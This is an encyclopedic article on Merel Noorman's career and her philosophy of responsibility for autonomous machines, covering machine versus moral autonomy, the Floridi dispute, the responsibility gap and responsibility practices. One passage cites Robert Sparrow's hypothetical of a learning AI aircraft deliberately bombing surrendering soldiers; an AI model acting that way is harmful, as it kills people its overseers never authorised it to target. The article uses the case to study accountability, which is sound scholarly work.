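# Merel Noorman: career and work on responsibility for autonomous machines

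## Career, posts and teaching

Merel Noorman is a Dutch scholar who studies how people develop, use and govern artificial intelligence. Her best-known work is about who bears responsibility when machines act with little human supervision. She wrote the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on computing and moral responsibility. Philosophie.ch's page *Merel Noorman* lists editions of the entry from 2012, 2018 and 2023. She is now associate professor of Responsible AI at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, according to the university's staff page *Merel Noorman*. Until 2025 she was assistant professor at the Tilburg Institute for Law, Technology, and Society (TILT), part of Tilburg Law School.

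### Studies and doctorate

In a September 2023 Tilburg University interview, *Questions on rather than queries to ChatGPT*, Noorman said that she took a degree in AI at the University of Amsterdam and then a job at a company whose products included facial recognition software. She soon felt that AI had social aspects she was not getting round to exploring.

That led her to science and technology studies (STS), the study of how social choices shape science and technology, and how these in turn shape society. A speed bump is a simple example. Someone decides that cars on a certain street should go slower and has a bump built there. Some drivers then choose another street, and ambulances lose time. An STS scholar would study both how the decision was made and how the bump affected the neighbourhood.

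According to Tilburg University, she studied AI and STS at the University of Amsterdam and Edinburgh University. Its biography also says, without giving dates, that she worked outside academic research as managing director of the software company VicarVision and as an adviser to the Dutch Council for Social Development (Raad voor Maatschappelijke Ontwikkeling). VicarVision may be the company where she began her career, but she did not name her first employer in the interview.

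She then went to Maastricht for a doctorate in philosophy, on why people describe computers in human terms such as "intelligent" or "autonomous". She received the degree on 23 January 2009 for her thesis, *Mind the gap*. The Netherlands Graduate Research School of Science, Technology and Modern Culture, which Maastricht University helped to establish, includes the thesis in its book series. The school brings together scholars from several disciplines, so the thesis belongs to science and technology studies as much as to philosophy.

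### The project with Deborah Johnson

After her doctorate, Noorman worked with Deborah G. Johnson, professor of applied ethics in the University of Virginia's engineering school. Johnson was by then a senior figure in the ethics of computing. According to WGBH's *Deborah G. Johnson*, she ran workshops in 1994 and 1995, funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF), to prepare university teachers for courses on ethical issues in computing, and she won a prize from the American Philosophical Association in 2004.

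The NSF, a US government agency that funds research, also paid for the project with Noorman, "Ethics for Developing Technologies: An Analysis of Artificial Agent Technology", under grant 1058457. Noorman's exact position during the project is unclear. Tilburg University mentions research projects in the United States but gives no years and doesn't mention a post at the University of Virginia.

An artificial agent is software or a robot that carries out tasks for people with some independence from direct human control. A search engine, for example, selects and ranks results for a user's query without a person checking each choice. In *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (Technology and Society, 2017), Johnson and Noorman explain that these things are called agents because people deploy them to perform tasks on their behalf, and artificial because humans used to perform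 many of those tasks. The category also includes drones and autonomous cars, which have physical bodies as well as software.

Johnson and Noorman approached all of these as sociotechnical systems, meaning devices together with the people, rules and practices that make them work. They developed the idea, using the refrigerator in Johnson's kitchen as an example, in a chapter for *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*, a 2014 collection edited by the Dutch philosophers of technology Kroes and Verbeek.

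The refrigerator depends on many people, although it looks self-contained and some people might call it autonomous because its thermostat detects the temperature and signals other parts to raise or lower it. It keeps food cool only while it has power. For that, an electrician had to lay the wire behind the socket, the power company's employees have to come to work each day, and Johnson has to pay her bill. She also has to buy the food, put it in and close the door, and trucks and aeroplanes have to bring chilled food to her grocery store before she can buy it.

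In ordinary speech people leave all of this out and use "refrigerator" to mean the box of metal and plastic. Johnson and Noorman accept that this is convenient, since people can point to, move or sell a box. But they worry that it hides the human activity on which the box depends, which the STS scholar Lucy Suchman calls "offstage" activity. It is just as easy to lose sight of the designers, operators and maintenance staff behind a search engine or a drone.

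The project's main practical product was a set of recommendations for the people who develop artificial agents and for others who influence that development, including policy makers, financiers and journalists. Johnson and Noorman presented a draft at a workshop titled "Anticipatory Ethics, Responsibility and Artificial Agents" at the University of Virginia on 24 and 25 January 2013. Anticipatory ethics means examining the ethical issues of a technology while it is still at an early stage. Johnson and Noorman revised the draft in light of comments from the participants, a small group of experts in robotics, computer science, philosophy, ethics, law and policy.

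Johnson and Noorman (2014) published the final version in the winter 2014 issue of *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine*. (The web copy has a 2017 date, which can make the work look newer than it is. The acknowledgment also leaves out the last digit of the grant number, a nuisance for anyone who wants to look up the award.)

Three more joint publications came out of the project, all in 2014:

- the chapter with the refrigerator, "Artefactual Agency and Artefactual Moral Agency";
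- a short paper by Johnson and Noorman, *Principles for the Future Development of Artificial Agents*;
- a journal article by Noorman and Johnson, *Negotiating autonomy and responsibility in military robots* (2014).

Noorman's own article *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies* probably belongs with them. It appeared online in October 2013, and the PubMed database lists it as research with US government support but gives no grant number. A related piece, *Responsibility practices in robotic warfare*, came out in *Military Review* in May 2014.

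According to the author note in Johnson and Noorman, Noorman held a postdoctoral fellowship in Amsterdam in 2014 with the eHumanities Group of the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences. Maastricht University's research portal includes her 2014 article with Johnson on military robots, so she may also have had an appointment there. That is weak evidence, and Tilburg University's account of her career mentions Maastricht only for the doctorate.

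Tilburg University names the NSF, the Dutch research programme NWO-MVI and the European Union's fifth framework programme as funders of her projects on the ethical and social aspects of complex computer technologies. She helped to initiate some of these projects.

### Tilburg

Noorman joined TILT some time between 2014 and September 2023. Tilburg University's publication records mark *Responsibility Practices and Unmanned Military Technologies* (2014) as "externally published", meaning that she did not write it as a member of Tilburg's staff. In the September 2023 interview, she already appears as assistant professor of AI, robotics and STS.

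The move to TILT added law to her work. In the interview, she said she dealt with regulation as well as ethics, asking whether existing legislation is adequate for a new technology and, if not, what new laws should look like. She also insisted on watching what happens in practice instead of speculating.

One of her projects there was about using AI to distribute the electricity available in the Netherlands and keeping that use transparent. If a charging station doesn't have enough power for every car, an algorithm has to determine which cars charge first. It could serve cars in order of arrival or allow exceptions, and give everyone the same amount of power or different amounts. The designers also have to decide how much weight to give to safety, affordability, access and sustainability. Noorman saw her role as making such choices explicit and mobilising people to make them.

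Her students at Tilburg came from law and data science. She also taught in TILT's professional programme on big data, AI and law. She said she wanted to give people more insight into the context of a technology, so that they could tell which of its ethical questions call for action and which they can ignore. She considered this especially important for her students, as the new generation. When ChatGPT arrived, she had to improve her own skills quickly to stay ahead of her students in examinations.

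She was still at TILT on 5 June 2024, when she gave an invited talk in Delft, *Meaningful Human-AI interaction?* (2024), in a seminar series on AI in a digital society. She then edited a book on Johnson's work, published in April 2025, with Mario Verdicchio, a researcher at the University of Bergamo who writes on AI, computer art and the philosophy of computer science. The author notes on the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln's site still list Noorman in Tilburg. Publishers often collect such notes well before a book appears, so these may have been out of date by that spring, but a course in May 2025 also listed her at TILT.

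### Amsterdam

She most likely changed jobs between May and December 2025, since the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences had her staff page online by December. Whether she has left Tilburg University entirely is less certain. Its research portal still listed her in March 2026, but universities are often slow to remove such profiles, so this is not evidence of a current appointment.

Noorman's English job title is "associate professor" on the staff page, but was "associate lecturer in Responsible IT" on Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Team and contact* page in June 2026. Both are probably translations of the Dutch title "associate lector". The university translates "lector" as "professor" for Pascal Wiggers, who leads the Responsible IT research group to which Noorman belongs. According to the university, Wiggers was associate professor of Responsible AI before he became head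 of the group on 1 April 2024.

AcademicTransfer's job advertisement *Associate Lector Responsible AI* describes a post of this kind, although it may not be the vacancy that Noorman filled. The post was for 32 hours a week and required a doctorate, at least three years of relevant experience and some hands-on experience of AI development. An associate lector does independent research on the social and ethical impact of AI, including its effects on creative producers and on values such as autonomy and non-discrimination. The associate lector also manages projects with outside partners, writes grant proposals, helps develop the curriculum and represents the group at conferences.

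This work is more practical than the philosophy of her years with Johnson. The group studies and builds algorithms and prototypes, mostly for the public sector, the media and the creative industries. According to *About the research group Responsible IT*, it also works with the Municipality of Amsterdam on digital technology for the city. Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Responsible IT* lists projects that include using AI to simplify government communication and an app that helps parents and children with low literacy read together. The group also presents the AI, Media & Democracy Lab, which works on AI applications that strengthen the democratic role of the media. Within the group, Noorman focuses on the democratization of AI, particularly in public services, media and the creative industries.

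She has two advisory roles besides the Amsterdam post. Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences lists her as a member of the ethics committee of Enschede, a municipality in the eastern Netherlands, and of the information ethics working group of UNESCO's Information for All Programme.

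## What it means to call a machine autonomous

Machine autonomy is a machine's capacity to perform a task for some time without human intervention. The refrigerator in Johnson's example has a small degree of it. Moral autonomy is a person's capacity to act freely for their own reasons. Philosophers commonly tie moral autonomy to responsibility, because moral rules make no sense for a being that cannot choose how to act. A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and that others can hold responsible for what it does.

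Noorman and Johnson worry that people slide from machine autonomy to moral autonomy because one word covers both. The faulty reasoning goes like this:

- The drone is autonomous.
- Autonomous beings answer for what they do.
- So the drone answers for what it does, or the people who built it and fly it answer for less.

The argument that a drone is responsible for what it does because it is autonomous uses "autonomous" in two senses. The drone is autonomous because it can fly without a pilot at the controls, whereas people are responsible for what they do because they act on their own reasons. Working without supervision is not enough to make something responsible, since a refrigerator does that too and is not to blame when milk spoils. To hold the drone responsible as people are, someone would first have to show that it has reasons of its own, and flying without a pilot is no evidence of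 that.

In the third recommendation from their joint project, published in Technology and Society, Johnson and Noorman ask anyone who calls an artificial agent autonomous to specify what they mean. Otherwise, they warn, people may conclude that the machine can be responsible or that humans are less responsible for it. The second conclusion is probably more dangerous in practice, because few people would try to prosecute a drone, but its manufacturer could benefit from the idea that the drone made its own decision.

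Developers may have an incentive to exaggerate when they present a technology to funders and the public. Policy makers, lawyers, researchers and journalists then repeat these claims.

### Analogies between people and machines

Noorman was already working on this problem in her doctoral thesis, *Mind the gap: a critique of human/technology analogies in artificial agents discourse*. Comparisons with living things were well established in the field by then. Bryson (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, quotes a 1993 conference description that uses "animats" for the conceptual links between animals and synthetic agents.

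In their 2014 chapter for Kroes and Verbeek, Johnson and Noorman cite the thesis for the point that thinking about a program as if it were an agent helps people understand and design it. So the thesis probably did not call for giving up such comparisons.

They add that a metaphor can mislead by drawing attention to what two things have in common and away from their differences. Someone who thinks of tax software as a personal accountant, for example, might overlook what a human accountant does that the software does not. Comparing a machine to a human can also give a false sense of understanding when people poorly understand the human trait, as they do with consciousness.

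### Autonomy in military robots

In their article on military robots, Noorman and Johnson apply this criticism to a case where a mistake about responsibility could lead to deaths. They begin by observing that people use "autonomy" as a metaphor when talking about robots. As a result, people often treat a robot's autonomy as a black box, discussing its effects without looking at how it works. People ask who is responsible for an autonomous robot before they have established what it does without human help.

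Noorman and Johnson then examine how the people who design and develop robots understand autonomy and how they "make" it. They argue that understanding this significantly changes the questions about responsibility.

Official definitions of autonomy can be much more modest than the public debate. In 2012 a task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, defined autonomy as a capability that makes a particular action of a system automatic or, within programmed boundaries, "self-governing". Under this definition, autonomy belongs to an action, such as landing, and people set its boundaries. But even military specialists used the term in very different ways. According to an article on the defence website War on the Rocks, "autonomous robot" might mean a Roomba vacuum cleaner to one person and a Terminator to another.

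Johnson and Noorman list three meanings that computer scientists give to machine autonomy:

- high-level automation, which they also call "high-end automation" in *Responsibility practices in robotic warfare*;
- the capacity to navigate by relying on a machine model of the surroundings;
- responsiveness to the surroundings, where sensors provide input and the agent responds as its programmers intended.

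Johnson and Noorman refer readers to the article on military robots for a fuller discussion. The differences matter because people would have to control each kind of robot differently. With high-level automation, much depends on whether the designers foresaw the robot's current situation. A robot that navigates by a model may choose a route nobody planned, so someone has to check that the model fits the terrain. If the robot simply responds to sensor readings, the main concerns are whether the sensors are accurate and whether the programmed response is suitable.

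People call a drone autonomous if it can take off from an aircraft carrier, fly between set points and land again without human intervention. But it may do this only under "normal conditions", and its operator may still have to monitor it when conditions are irregular. Johnson and Noorman write that to monitor it, she has to be continuously aware of the state of the aircraft and able to understand it. The designers therefore have to give her the right information in a form she can use, and her superiors have to train her and leave her enough time to watch.

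This requirement is demanding and probably becomes harder to meet as the drone improves. An operator who has had nothing to do for hours may not notice when she is needed. Johnson and Noorman explain what position she must be in but say little about how to keep her in that position.

The example also shows that the word "autonomous" doesn't specify which tasks a machine can do on its own. A drone that can land itself on a ship may be unable to choose a target in combat. Similarly, an "autonomous car" may be a driverless car or an ordinary one that can park itself, and policy makers would need different rules for each.

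How much a machine does alone also depends on what people decide. Most automatic pilots take over an aeroplane only when a human pilot flips a switch. Designers could instead have the system take over on a signal from another part of the aircraft or from someone on the ground. They could also give the system more and more of the decision about when to take control.

### Three kinds of agency

In their chapter for Kroes and Verbeek, Johnson and Noorman ask whether an artefact (any object made by humans) can be a moral agent. They find that people use "agency" in at least three senses, and that the answer depends on the sense.

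An artefact can be an agent in the sense of having causal efficacy, which means that it makes a difference to what happens. A playpen helps parents keep a child safe, and a landmine kills or maims. Johnson and Noorman accept that such artefacts are moral agents if this means only that they contribute to morally important outcomes. But artefacts have these effects only in combination with people.

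Some machines act on people's behalf. A traffic light does work that a police officer used to do, and a ventilator keeps a patient breathing. Johnson and Noorman are willing to call such machines moral agents too, because people have delegated morally important tasks to them. But they insist that the comparison with a human representative is a metaphor and that it does not hold for responsibility.

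A writer who hires a literary agent delegates both a task and responsibility for it. The agent can discuss the goals with her client and use her own judgment in negotiations. Others can ask her to explain her decisions, and may praise or blame her for them. People delegate tasks to artefacts, but not responsibility. If a clock's hands spin backwards, its owner thinks the clock is broken, not irresponsible, and blames whoever made it.

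Johnson and Noorman also argue that people let an artefact's behaviour vary only where the variation does not matter to them, as with a clock that is a few milliseconds out. This argument is less convincing for software that learns. People often use such software because they cannot write down the right rules in advance, and they may care a great deal which result they get. Their point about responsibility can still hold, since people choose to rely on the software.

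Johnson and Noorman argue that operating independently gives a machine no moral standing. They are responding to people who call an artefact an agent because they think it can decide and act for itself. In their view, moral autonomy does give a being moral standing, along with rights and responsibilities, but artefacts lack it because their behaviour only has causes, whereas people also act for reasons.

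A defender of artificial moral agents could reply that human thinking is a kind of computation, so a computer might one day have moral autonomy too. Johnson and Noorman answer that the computer would only simulate moral autonomy, and they point out that nobody knows how such a machine would work. In their view, defenders who argue this way are treating a metaphor that helps people understand machines as a reason to give machines a new status.

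The answer about simulation is not very strong. If human autonomy is a form of computation, it is unclear why the same process in a computer would be only an imitation. Johnson and Noorman expressly leave aside whether autonomy can be explained as computation, so they cannot rule out that possibility.

Johnson and Noorman's practical argument is better. People behave differently when they expect to answer for the results, so anyone who wants artefacts to behave well should keep holding people responsible for designing and deploying them. They see a risk in spreading moral agency over a whole sociotechnical system. If a shooting is the joint act of the gun, the person who fired it, the manufacturer, the seller and the policy makers, responsibility could end up "everywhere and nowhere".

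### The dispute with Floridi and Sanders

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, and J. W. Sanders defended a different view in their 2004 article "On the morality of artificial agents". They count some artificial agents as moral agents but don't consider those agents responsible. Floridi restated the position in the collection edited by Kroes and Verbeek.

Floridi argues that whether something is an agent depends on the "level of abstraction", which is the set of features that an observer takes into account. At a given level, an agent has to meet three conditions:

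- It is interactive: it and its surroundings can act on each other.
- It is autonomous: it can change its state without this being a direct response to something outside it.
- It is adaptable: its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

Autonomy in this sense requires even less than most engineers have in mind. It has nothing to do with acting on reasons.

Floridi illustrates the conditions with Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie built from matchboxes and described in 1961. There are about 300 boxes, one for each position it may have to move from, and each contains coloured beads that stand for the possible moves. The person running Menace draws a bead at random from the right box and makes that move. If Menace loses, the person removes the beads that led to the loss. After a draw, the person doubles each bead played, and after a win,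 quadruples it. After enough games, Menace never loses.

Someone who watches a series of games sees Menace change how it plays, so at that level it is adaptable and counts as an agent. Someone who can also see the boxes and the instructions finds only a fixed rule for adding and removing beads, so at that level Menace is neither adaptable nor an agent.

Floridi counts an agent as a moral agent if it can also cause moral good or evil. He imagines two agents, H and W, that monitor hospital patients and can change their own responses. H kills a patient and W cures one. One is a human and the other is software, but an observer who sees only their behaviour cannot tell which is which. Floridi concludes that both are moral agents.

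Floridi agrees that it would be ridiculous to blame software, but he claims that software can be accountable, meaning that it can be the source of something morally good or bad. Responsibility also requires the right mental states. Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother without knowing who they were, was accountable but not responsible. Floridi also gives the example of a search-and-rescue dog, which does good by finding missing people although it treats the search as a game.

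Floridi never infers responsibility from machine autonomy, so he does not make the mistake that Noorman and Johnson warn against. What he means by "accountable" is close to what they call causal efficacy, so part of the dispute is about words. Philip Brey, another contributor to the collection, thinks it unsatisfactory to drop responsibility from the definition of a moral agent, because philosophers have traditionally linked the two strongly. He suggests calling the most advanced systems "quasi-moral agents" instead.

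But there is also a real disagreement about what to do when something goes wrong. Floridi's best argument is that it can be very hard to find a person to hold accountable. Teams write software, often using components of uncertain origin, and others maintain it for years. Programs can also interact in ways that nobody could foresee. He proposes dealing directly with the artificial agent by monitoring and modifying it, disconnecting it or, in the worst case, deleting it.

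Johnson and Noorman could accept all of these measures as maintenance. Their best reply is that repairing or deleting a program does not make its developers more careful next time. The difficulty of finding the responsible people is also a poor reason to stop looking for them.

The Menace example seems to support their side. Floridi says that much modern software counts as an agent for its users because they cannot see the code. The company that wrote the software often can see the code, and may be the one hiding it. It would be odd if a company could make its product more of a moral agent by telling customers less about how it works.

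Floridi has since extended his view to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, arguing that their makers have "liberated agency from intelligence". Van Lier, a philosopher at the University of Konstanz, disagrees, arguing that current models need cognitive processes to produce meaningful output. Their disagreement is about intelligence and leaves open whether such a model could be responsible for anything.

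### Moral agents "for now"

Noorman returned to moral agency in 2025 in *Computer Ethics Across Disciplines*, the book on Johnson's work edited with Verdicchio (Noorman and Verdicchio, 2025). It brings together philosophers, computer scientists, cognitive scientists and STS scholars, and focuses on who is accountable for algorithms. In the abstract of the opening chapter, *Editors’ Introduction*, Noorman and Verdicchio (2025) describe humans as "the only (for now) full-fledged moral agents". Humans therefore have to work out ethical ways of using computers and decide who is responsible when something goes wrong.

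The words "for now" leave open the possibility that this could change. In 2014 Johnson and Noorman wrote that the idea of machines with moral autonomy "seems misconceived", which sounds more final. But they also wrote that the status of humans and things is not fixed, since people establish it over time through their practices. Noorman may therefore mean that machines could one day acquire the necessary capacities, or that people could decide to treat them as moral agents. The second reading fits her earlier work better, but the phrase appears only in a parenthesis in a jointly written abstract, so it is weak evidence for either reading.

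Other recent work supports her view of present systems. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency and autonomy, partly because they work within rigid, pre-programmed objectives. That reason needs rechecking as developers build agents for longer and less closely specified tasks.

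Johnson and Noorman's practical argument is less affected by such changes, because developers will respond to the prospect of being held responsible however capable their machines become. The argument could eventually apply to machines too, if a machine changed its conduct because it expected praise or blame. The roboticist Thomas Hellström has argued that people will be inclined to consider robots responsible once robots do this.

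## Who is responsible for what autonomous machines do

Noorman sets out the general problem in "Computing and Moral Responsibility" (2012), her entry for the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. She mostly surveys other people's views there, and defends her own position in her 2013 and 2014 papers, some of which she wrote with Johnson.

### Three conditions for responsibility

Roughly, a person is morally responsible when she acts voluntarily and the outcome makes it appropriate to praise or blame her. Someone who sees a stranger drowning may deserve praise for a rescue or blame for walking away. Responsibility also covers duties a person has before anything goes wrong.

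Philosophers disagree about the details, but Noorman finds that most accounts share three conditions:

- Causal contribution: the person had some control over what happened.
- Knowledge: she was able to consider the possible consequences.
- Freedom: she could choose how to act.

Computers make it hard to tell who meets the causal condition. A classic example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer. Over two years in the 1980s, it gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to the deaths of three. Leveson and Turner, who analysed the accidents, found software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims about reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports. They found it hard to blame a single person because any one of these failures might not have been fatal without the others.

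Philosophers call this the problem of "many hands". It makes it harder to find the person who should answer for the harm and make amends. Noorman points out that it does not remove responsibility, because many of the people involved could have acted differently.

Computers can also affect what people know. One Therac-25 operator testified that she had become used to the machine's cryptic error messages, most of which did not concern patient safety. She tended to ignore them and so missed an overdose. People can also trust a computer too much. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes, which carried an automated defence system called Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Two warships nearby had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. Their captains didn't challenge the Vincennes because they thought its crew had information from Aegis that they themselves lacked.

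Automation can also reduce people's freedom to act. In several countries, computer systems now largely decide on student loans, social benefits and speeding tickets. Noorman cites Bovens and Zouridis, who argue that responsibility for these decisions has moved from the officials who meet citizens to the managers and computer experts who turn rules into algorithms.

Noorman concludes that traditional models of responsibility are too narrow, because they fit cases where one person acts and the results are directly visible. She then surveys two responses. Some philosophers, such as Floridi and Sanders, extend moral agency to machines, while others rethink responsibility itself. She does not choose between them in the entry and says there is no clear consensus.

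### The responsibility gap

The best-known argument that nobody may be responsible comes from Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). It has five steps:

1. People traditionally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible, morally and legally, for what it does.
2. This is fair only if the manufacturer or operator can control the machine or predict its behaviour.
3. Some machines learn as they operate, and nobody can in principle predict what they will do.
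4. So it is unfair to hold the manufacturer or operator responsible for what these machines do.
5. Society must therefore either stop using them or accept that no human is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

Matthias thinks that giving up learning machines is unrealistic, so he expects a gap.

The argument builds on an ordinary excuse. If a driver has looked after her car and the brakes suddenly fail, few people would blame her for the crash. Matthias in effect extends this excuse to everyone who makes or runs a learning machine. But people do not always accept the excuse. Someone who lets a dog that bites run loose in a playground cannot predict which child it will bite, but is still to blame if it bites one.

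In their recommendations in Technology and Society, Johnson and Noorman reply that any responsibility gap would come from human decisions. They accept that people may be unable to control a learning machine directly or predict it fully. But someone still has to decide whether the machine is reliable and safe enough for its task. If people release machines for which nobody can fairly be responsible, they will have chosen to trust particular learning algorithms and to do without practices that assign responsibility to human decision makers.

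Matthias could respond that he already allowed for a decision, since he says society could stop using the machines. So the disagreement is largely about how much choice people have. Johnson and Noorman have the better case because there are more than two options. A hospital could use a learning system to schedule appointments but not to set doses of medicine, or let it suggest doses that a doctor has to approve.

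Their 2014 claim that humans would understand such machines "at some level" has held up less well than the rest of their reply. In the current edition of her entry, Noorman says that opaque machine-learning algorithms make it even harder to understand what a computer is doing. But their reply doesn't depend on much understanding, because a company that doesn't know how its product will behave can still be asked why it sold the product.

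Johnson and Noorman also think worrying about an inevitable gap distracts people from the more urgent task of developing machines for which humans can be responsible. Filler (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*. He thinks the debate on military AI is drawn to two extremes, fear of runaway machines and confidence that faster processing and better data can solve the problems of war, and that both distract from a more immediate danger. He begins with the American admiral Hyman Rickover's remark, in 1961 testimony on radiation safety, that people who delegate responsibility still have it.

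### The principle and the recommendations

Johnson and Noorman begin their recommendations with the principle that human beings are responsible for the behaviour of artificial agents. Their shorter paper on principles starts from the claim that humans "are and always should be held responsible" for machines, including those that learn. Both papers are proposals based on a reading of popular, technical and scholarly literature, and the recommendations also draw on comments from the Virginia workshop.

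Their first recommendation is to understand artificial agents as sociotechnical systems. They give the example of a robot that finds its own way around a hospital to deliver telemedicine, which is medical care at a distance. Most people would see that the engineers have to make the robot safe and that its users have to use it as intended. Johnson and Noorman point to others who are easier to overlook:

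- engineers on the design team, who had to make sure that the robot was adequately tested;
- the hospital, which has to train the people who operate and maintain it;
- the hospital's representatives in the purchase, who had to make sure that it would not conflict with other procedures.

Suppose the robot blocks a corridor during an emergency. It may have worked as its engineers specified, and the nurse who sent it may have followed the manual. The buyer may have made the mistake by never asking how staff use that corridor.

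The second recommendation is to deal with responsibility early in a technology's development, which often doesn't happen. Engineers had been developing drones for over fifty years before the debate about responsibility gained momentum. Google was already testing its autonomous car on the street when people began to argue about whether liability laws in California and Nevada covered it. By then, earlier design decisions may have ruled out some ways of assigning responsibility.

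Designers who think about responsibility early can, for example, build in a recorder to help investigators work out what happened in an accident, or design an interface that makes it easier for an operator to act responsibly. Johnson and Noorman acknowledge that at an early stage nobody knows quite what the technology will look like or how people will use it. A recorder is of limited use if its designers didn't anticipate which data investigators would need.

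Johnson and Noorman ask for care with the word "autonomous". Their fourth recommendation, which contains their most distinctive idea, is to think about responsibility in terms of practices.

### Responsibility practices

Responsibility practices are the established ways a community understands, assigns and enforces responsibility. A new engineer, for instance, learns from training manuals, codes of ethics and colleagues what others expect of her. If she falls short, a colleague may speak to her privately or her manager may raise it in an annual evaluation. After a disaster such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the public may demand an explanation from the whole profession.

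Some practices for assigning responsibility are unsettled. If a search engine returns pornography in response to an innocent query, some people would blame the person who typed the query, and others would blame the search engine's designers or the owners of the website.

Practices can also make it easier to avoid responsibility. In her entry, Noorman reports that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum saw accountability steadily eroding in the 1990s as society came to rely on computers. Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability: the problem of many hands, the acceptance of bugs as inevitable, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies' claim to own software without accepting liability for it. A software licence, for example, may assert the manufacturer's ownership of a program while disclaiming any responsibility for whether it works.

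Noorman applies the idea to drones in *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies*. She argues that continuing negotiations among those involved determine whether people count as responsible for a military robot. These negotiations cover what the technology should do and mean, what responsibility is, and how best to assign it.

Her example is the introduction of drones in the US armed forces. In their recommendations, Johnson and Noorman cite her article and summarise the changes. Pilots had to learn new skills, commanders had to develop new strategies, and the forces adopted new procedures and protocols. Decision-making also changed significantly, so people inside and outside the military had to work out new ways of assigning responsibility. Johnson and Noorman take the growing media debate about drone warfare as a sign that in 2014 the United States was still developing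 its norms, policies and laws.

In the paper on principles, they describe what this means for a soldier who presses a button to deploy a drone. She has orders about when to press it and when not to. Her training, military culture, and seeing what happens to others who fail all reinforce her sense of responsibility. The room she works in and her equipment can make it easier or harder to do what her superiors expect.

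The drone article makes a conceptual argument and illustrates it with a case. The case is good evidence that an organisation can rearrange responsibility around a new machine, which counts against the idea that technology alone determines who is responsible. It is weaker evidence against Matthias's argument, which is about machines that learn, because these drones had human pilots. It also does not show whether the new arrangements were fair, particularly to civilians harmed by drones.

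Johnson and Noorman brought the argument to a military audience in *Responsibility practices in robotic warfare*, drawing on the Defense Science Board's 2012 report on autonomy. They argue that responsibility is best understood as a set of practices built on a distribution of tasks, though they admit that at first glance it may seem that humans should not be held responsible for what autonomous robots do. For an officer who receives a new robot, this suggests working out which tasks it will take over, which ones people will keep, and who is responsible for each.

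They also note that the board wants changes to existing interfaces. This matters for responsibility because an operator can act only on what the interface shows her. According to a blogger's summary, *human factors ethics and morality* (2014), they discuss collaborative robots that would seek a human operator's command for major decisions. They also describe robots that would be more flexible and less predictable than automated systems but would still work within goals, rules or norms that people set beforehand.

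Governments also negotiate over responsibility for such weapons. Bode and colleagues (2023) found that talks at the United Nations had stalled. They argued that without global rules, what states do with autonomous weapons would continue to shape the norms of warfare.

### Harm that nobody could foresee

Deciding to deploy a machine may not make anyone blameworthy for harm nobody could have foreseen. This objection comes from the literature and follows from the knowledge condition in Noorman's own entry.

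*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024) describes an example from the philosopher Robert Sparrow. An aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The AI can learn from experience and make its own decisions, so its actions are somewhat unpredictable and no human fully controls them. Sparrow argues that it would be unfair to hold the programmers or the commanding officer responsible, and that it makes no sense to punish the machine.

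Nyholm offers a good reply in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018). In practice, engineers and commanding officers put a military robot on the battlefield to add to what their own side can do. There might be a real responsibility gap if the robot had appeared there out of nowhere, but Nyholm concludes that these people clearly bear significant responsibility, and that the hard question is which of them bears the most.

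A person can also be to blame for an earlier decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, whose work Noorman discusses in her entry, give the example of a drunk driver who causes a serious accident. He may have been too drunk at the time to meet the conditions for responsibility, but he chose to drink too much. Similarly, an officer who sends out a weapon knowing that it might attack people in ways she can't predict is risking other people's lives. She can be to blame for taking that risk even if she could not have foreseen a particular attack.

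These replies work when people could have foreseen the general kind of harm. They work less well when a carefully tested machine does something that no reasonable person would have thought to test for. Noorman mentions an early case in which a programmer released an experimental "worm", a program that copies itself, on the internet, and it spread much faster than he expected. Nobody would accept that excuse today, but few people then had experience with worms, so it is less clear that he was negligent.

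Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that there are four responsibility gaps, which concern culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Active responsibility is the duty to make sure that a system does as little harm as possible. Johnson and Noorman's reply to Matthias probably succeeds for most of these kinds of responsibility, because people can agree beforehand who has to explain an accident, compensate the victims and prevent another one. But it probably doesn't account for all blame, because no agreement can make someone culpable if they took every reasonable precaution.

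### Why humans should always be responsible

Another objection, which does not come from a published critic, is that two of Johnson and Noorman's claims seem to conflict. They say that who is responsible for an outcome depends on the responsibility practices in that context, but also that humans should always be held responsible for machines.

Johnson and Noorman admit that people might stop expecting anyone to answer for what some machines do. Suppose this happened with the losses that trading software causes. If responsibility depends only on practices, nobody would then be responsible for those losses, and nothing in the practices would show that this was a mistake. The claim that humans should always be responsible therefore needs some other basis.

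The most promising basis is the practical argument that people take more care when they expect to answer for the results. Noorman's survey reports Nissenbaum's argument that accountability gives people a strong incentive to reduce the harms and risks of computer systems. This is a good reason to keep humans responsible whatever the current practices are. But it doesn't quite justify "always", since it wouldn't apply where holding people responsible made no difference to what they did.

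Judging practices only by their usefulness could also justify punishing an innocent engineer, since this might frighten other engineers into working more carefully. To rule this out, Johnson and Noorman would have to say that practices should be fair as well as useful. The obvious test of fairness is whether the person had some control, knowledge and freedom. These are the three conditions that Noorman finds hard to apply to computing, so her account of practices seems to need them as a check.

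### Blaming the operator

Practices can also put responsibility on the wrong person. In the 2023 edition of her entry, Noorman describes this problem using Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, and Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an accident despite having had very limited control over the system. The media and the public tend to blame the nearest person, such as a pilot or a maintenance worker, instead of the technology or the decision makers higher up.

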